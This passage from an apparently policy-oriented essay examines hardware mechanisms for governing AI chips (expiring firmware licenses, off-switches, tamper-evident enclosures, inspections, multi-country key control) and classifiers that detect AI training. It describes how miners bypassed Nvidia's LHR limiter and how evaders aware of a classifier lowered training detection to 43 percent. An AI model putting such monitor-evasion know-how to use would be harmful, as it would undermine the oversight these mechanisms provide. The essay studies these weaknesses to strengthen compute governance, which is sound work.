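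CNAS is fairly optimistic. In its 2024 report, it finds that leading AI chips already have many of the parts needed for on-chip governance, and estimates that leading firms could close the gaps in 18 months to four years. It suggests starting with firmware licenses on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then making chips tamper-evident, and finally tamper-proof. Ansari adds the four more years that CNAS estimates such chips would take to become widespread, so if work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the small group of countries that now makes advanced chips could lose control of the industry between about 2032 and 2036, and with it the ability to require these features.

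Ansari judges that hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches still need research and development. Attestation for a regulator needs only ordinary engineering if it relies on today's commercial features, but research if it must withstand a hostile state. Petrie's estimate of one year is broadly consistent with this, since it is for a firmware version that Petrie concedes is open to physical attack.

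*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, describes GPUs that would drop to 1 percent of their normal performance when a license expired, according to Ansari. An unlicensed vGPU for Compute similarly drops to an idle level. RAND also found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and called for more research on mechanisms that an adversary physically possesses.

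These studies make little use of Nvidia's record. Ansari's taxonomy doesn't discuss the LHR mining limiter, the data-center clause or vGPU licensing, and CNAS's summary of its report doesn't mention them either. O'Gara and colleagues allude to breaches of Nvidia's terms of service and mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines refitting gaming cards for AI data centers. But their example of a commercial licensing system is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a chip. RAND draws the same comparison, according to Ansari. Petrie's 2024 paper does cite the mining limiter, but only to compare engineering difficulty.

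vGPU licensing is a closer precedent than Intel On Demand in at least one respect, since it already runs on the data-center GPUs that governments want to control. The mining limiter would have been useful to these studies for a different reason. It has a public record of failures, and a proposal's designers could ask whether their own system would have survived each one.

### Attackers with more to gain

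The case for treating Nvidia's limits as precedents is that the technical parts exist, Nvidia has operated them for years, and large customers have put up with them. The first two points are strong. vGPU licensing shows that a chipmaker can issue expiring permits at scale, even to isolated sites, without driving customers away. But customers accepted these permits as a condition of using an optional product, and they could still use the whole GPU without it. They might react differently to a permit that could stop every chip they own.

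The main objection to using these precedents is that Nvidia's limits faced weak opponents. CNAS distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same distinction. In "minimally adversarial" settings, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In "covertly adversarial" settings, they spend substantial amounts but still hide what they are doing. In "openly adversarial" settings, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

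Companies that buy vGPU licenses fit the first setting. A country secretly breaking a treaty would fit the second, and one using smuggled chips on its own territory would fit the third. Miners fit none of them, because they spent little but had no reason to hide. Nvidia's commercial limits therefore provide almost no evidence about the second and third settings, which matter most to governments. The slower links on the A800 and H800 come closest. Nobody is known to have restored them to full speed, but Nvidia set that limit at the factory and could not have renewed or withdrawn it later.

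Attackers could have far more money to spend on unlocking each AI chip than miners stood to gain from unlocking a gaming card. The main attacker in Petrie's 2025 paper is a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion, and the aim is to stop it from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If the project paid $40,000 for each of 10,000 chips, it would have $60,000 per chip left for unlocking them. A miner who unlocked an RTX 3080 Ti in May 2022 could hope to gain a few hundred dollars at most.

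Rohlf (2024), who is skeptical of these mechanisms, argues that the attacker's cost per chip matters most. If every chip has the same software flaw, an attacker can find it once and use it everywhere. A flaw that cost $50 million to find would cost only $5,000 per chip if used on 10,000 chips. Rohlf wants attackers to have to do expensive work on every chip, such as extracting a different key from each. The mining limiter supports this argument, because a few programmers worked out how to bypass it and the other miners just downloaded the result.

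Embedded off-switches partly answer Rohlf's objection, since they would multiply the physical work needed to bypass the controls on each chip. They could still share a flaw, because a mistake in one block's design would be in all its copies. Petrie would therefore put several different designs in the same chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

Another reply, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is that firmware limits don't have to be perfect, because their purpose is to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. This is reasonable, but a limit that disabled most smuggled chips could still fail to stop a project like DeepSeek's, even if it held back a much larger one. If a limit had disabled 90 percent of the 140,000 chips that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024, the remaining 14,000 would have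 been nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but only about a seventh of the 100,000 that a leading developer might use. And if attackers found a flaw shared by the chips, the share disabled could drop from 90 percent to almost nothing.

Chipmakers don't currently promise to resist this kind of attacker. In October 2025, after researchers spied on encrypted data by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its protection did not cover physical attacks. That position is sensible for a cloud company's server behind a locked door, but it would not be for a chip whose owner is the suspect. O'Gara and colleagues add that the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper.

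### Data-center chips and inspectors

AI chips are in some ways easier to govern than gaming cards. Data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A $400 protective enclosure would more than double the price of an RTX 3060 but add only 1 percent to the price of a $40,000 AI chip. Large AI developers also keep thousands of chips in one building, where an inspector can find them, while gaming cards are spread across too many homes to inspect.

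Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip either. Suppose a data center holds 10,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 100 of them. An inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, if tampering leaves visible traces and the owner can't swap chips around beforehand. This is why Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware when the attacker is a state. A state's laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands without leaving traces is much harder.

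The advantage depends on inspectors being able to reach the chips. They cannot reach smuggled chips, whose owners can take their time opening them without worrying about leaving traces. Inspections therefore suit chips whose location is known, while expiring permits suit missing chips, whose permits a regulator can stop renewing. But the lock on a missing chip has to hold without help from inspectors, so these chips need the tamper-proof hardware that CNAS expects to come last.

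Stronger hardware protection could include sensors that erase a chip's keys, or even destroy the chip, if someone opens its enclosure. But a false alarm could then ruin a chip that costs as much as a car. AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let out a lot of heat, and technicians need some way to repair a faulty machine.

### Sales, keys and trust

Nvidia enforced its commercial limits to protect its own sales, while a government may ask it to enforce a limit that reduces them. CNAS proposed giving chipmakers export access in return for security features. This would give a chipmaker a good reason to install the features but a much weaker reason to make sure they keep working, since reporting a flaw could lose it sales in a market it had just gained access to.

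Petrie deals with this partly by having a regulator approve each permit, leaving the manufacturer at most to distribute it. Petrie also recommends outside testing and suggests that manufacturers pay rewards to people who find flaws, or that governments relax export controls only if nobody finds a serious flaw. These additions would give a chipmaker a financial interest in a secure design, though probably a less direct one than its interest in a vGPU fee.

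A foreign government would worry instead about who controls the firmware. Petrie's firmware design uses two signing keys, the regulator's for permits and the manufacturer's for firmware. Several countries could share control of permits, for instance by requiring two-thirds of the countries to sign each one. But the chip reads the regulators' public key from its firmware, so whoever can sign new firmware could replace that key or remove the permit check. If Nvidia alone held the firmware key, a treaty partner would have to trust both Nvidia and the US government, which can give Nvidia orders.

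O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing chips to accept an update to these mechanisms only if several countries have approved it. In the 2025 design, the permit key is part of the circuit, so new firmware can't change it. Other countries would still need to know that the manufacturer built the circuit as promised. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

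The embedded design also addresses part of Nvidia's objection to single-point controls, because no single block can stop the chip. The authorizer's keys are still a central weakness. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licenses, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes storing backups in different places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. Ansari thinks the technology for remote disablement is more advanced than the politics. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and has no power to switch them off.

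A treaty partner could also use evidence that doesn't come from the vendor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests ways to measure a GPU's activity without trusting its firmware or built-in counters. The GPU runs tasks with known demands, such as multiplying large matrices or reading data that should be in its own memory, while its performance is measured. A GPU that is busy with something else should perform differently. These tests could help an inspector check whether a supposedly idle GPU is idle, but they wouldn't identify what a busy GPU is running.

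### Recognizing AI training

Unlike Ethereum mining, AI training has no fixed algorithm that a chip could detect. Training is mostly multiplication and addition, as are many scientific simulations, and running a finished model uses much of the same arithmetic.

Classifiers nevertheless do well when nobody is trying to fool them. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. According to *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98 percent accuracy overall from basic readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves. When the evader knew how the classifier worked, detection fell to 43 percent for a light method of adapting an existing model, but was still 88 percent for full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model.

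The gap between those last two figures is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that heavier training is harder to hide. Governments worry most about very large training runs, which last for weeks on thousands of GPUs and give a monitor many chances to detect them. Those chances help less if the evader can obtain the classifier and test a disguise in private. Splitting a run among several cloud companies also makes it harder to recognize, because no company sees all of it.

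Even 98 percent accuracy may be too low for an automatic limit. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training runs, and the classifier misclassifies 2 percent of each kind. It would catch 98 of the forbidden runs but also flag 198 permitted jobs, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. An investigator could check all 296 flagged jobs, but a chip that slowed down automatically, as LHR cards did, would disrupt the 198 permitted ones.

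Large jobs are especially sensitive to false alarms. If each GPU had a one-in-a-million chance per hour of being slowed by mistake, a gamer would probably never notice, but a training run on 10,000 GPUs would have one of these slowdowns about every 100 hours. One slow GPU can hold up all the others in the run.

A regulator would also need to trust the measurements. GPUs already count many of their own operations, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the chip's user can control and reset these counters. A limit on particular workloads would need counters that the owner can't change and a classifier that still works when the owner knows how it was trained. Even a fixed algorithm can be hard to limit, as with LHR, where NBMiner recovered much of the lost speed while leaving Nvidia's driver in place.

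Under offline licensing, the chip only has to count cycles, so it doesn't need to recognize what it is running. The regulator must instead decide in advance which owners to trust, and an owner with a valid permit could still use the chip for a forbidden training run.
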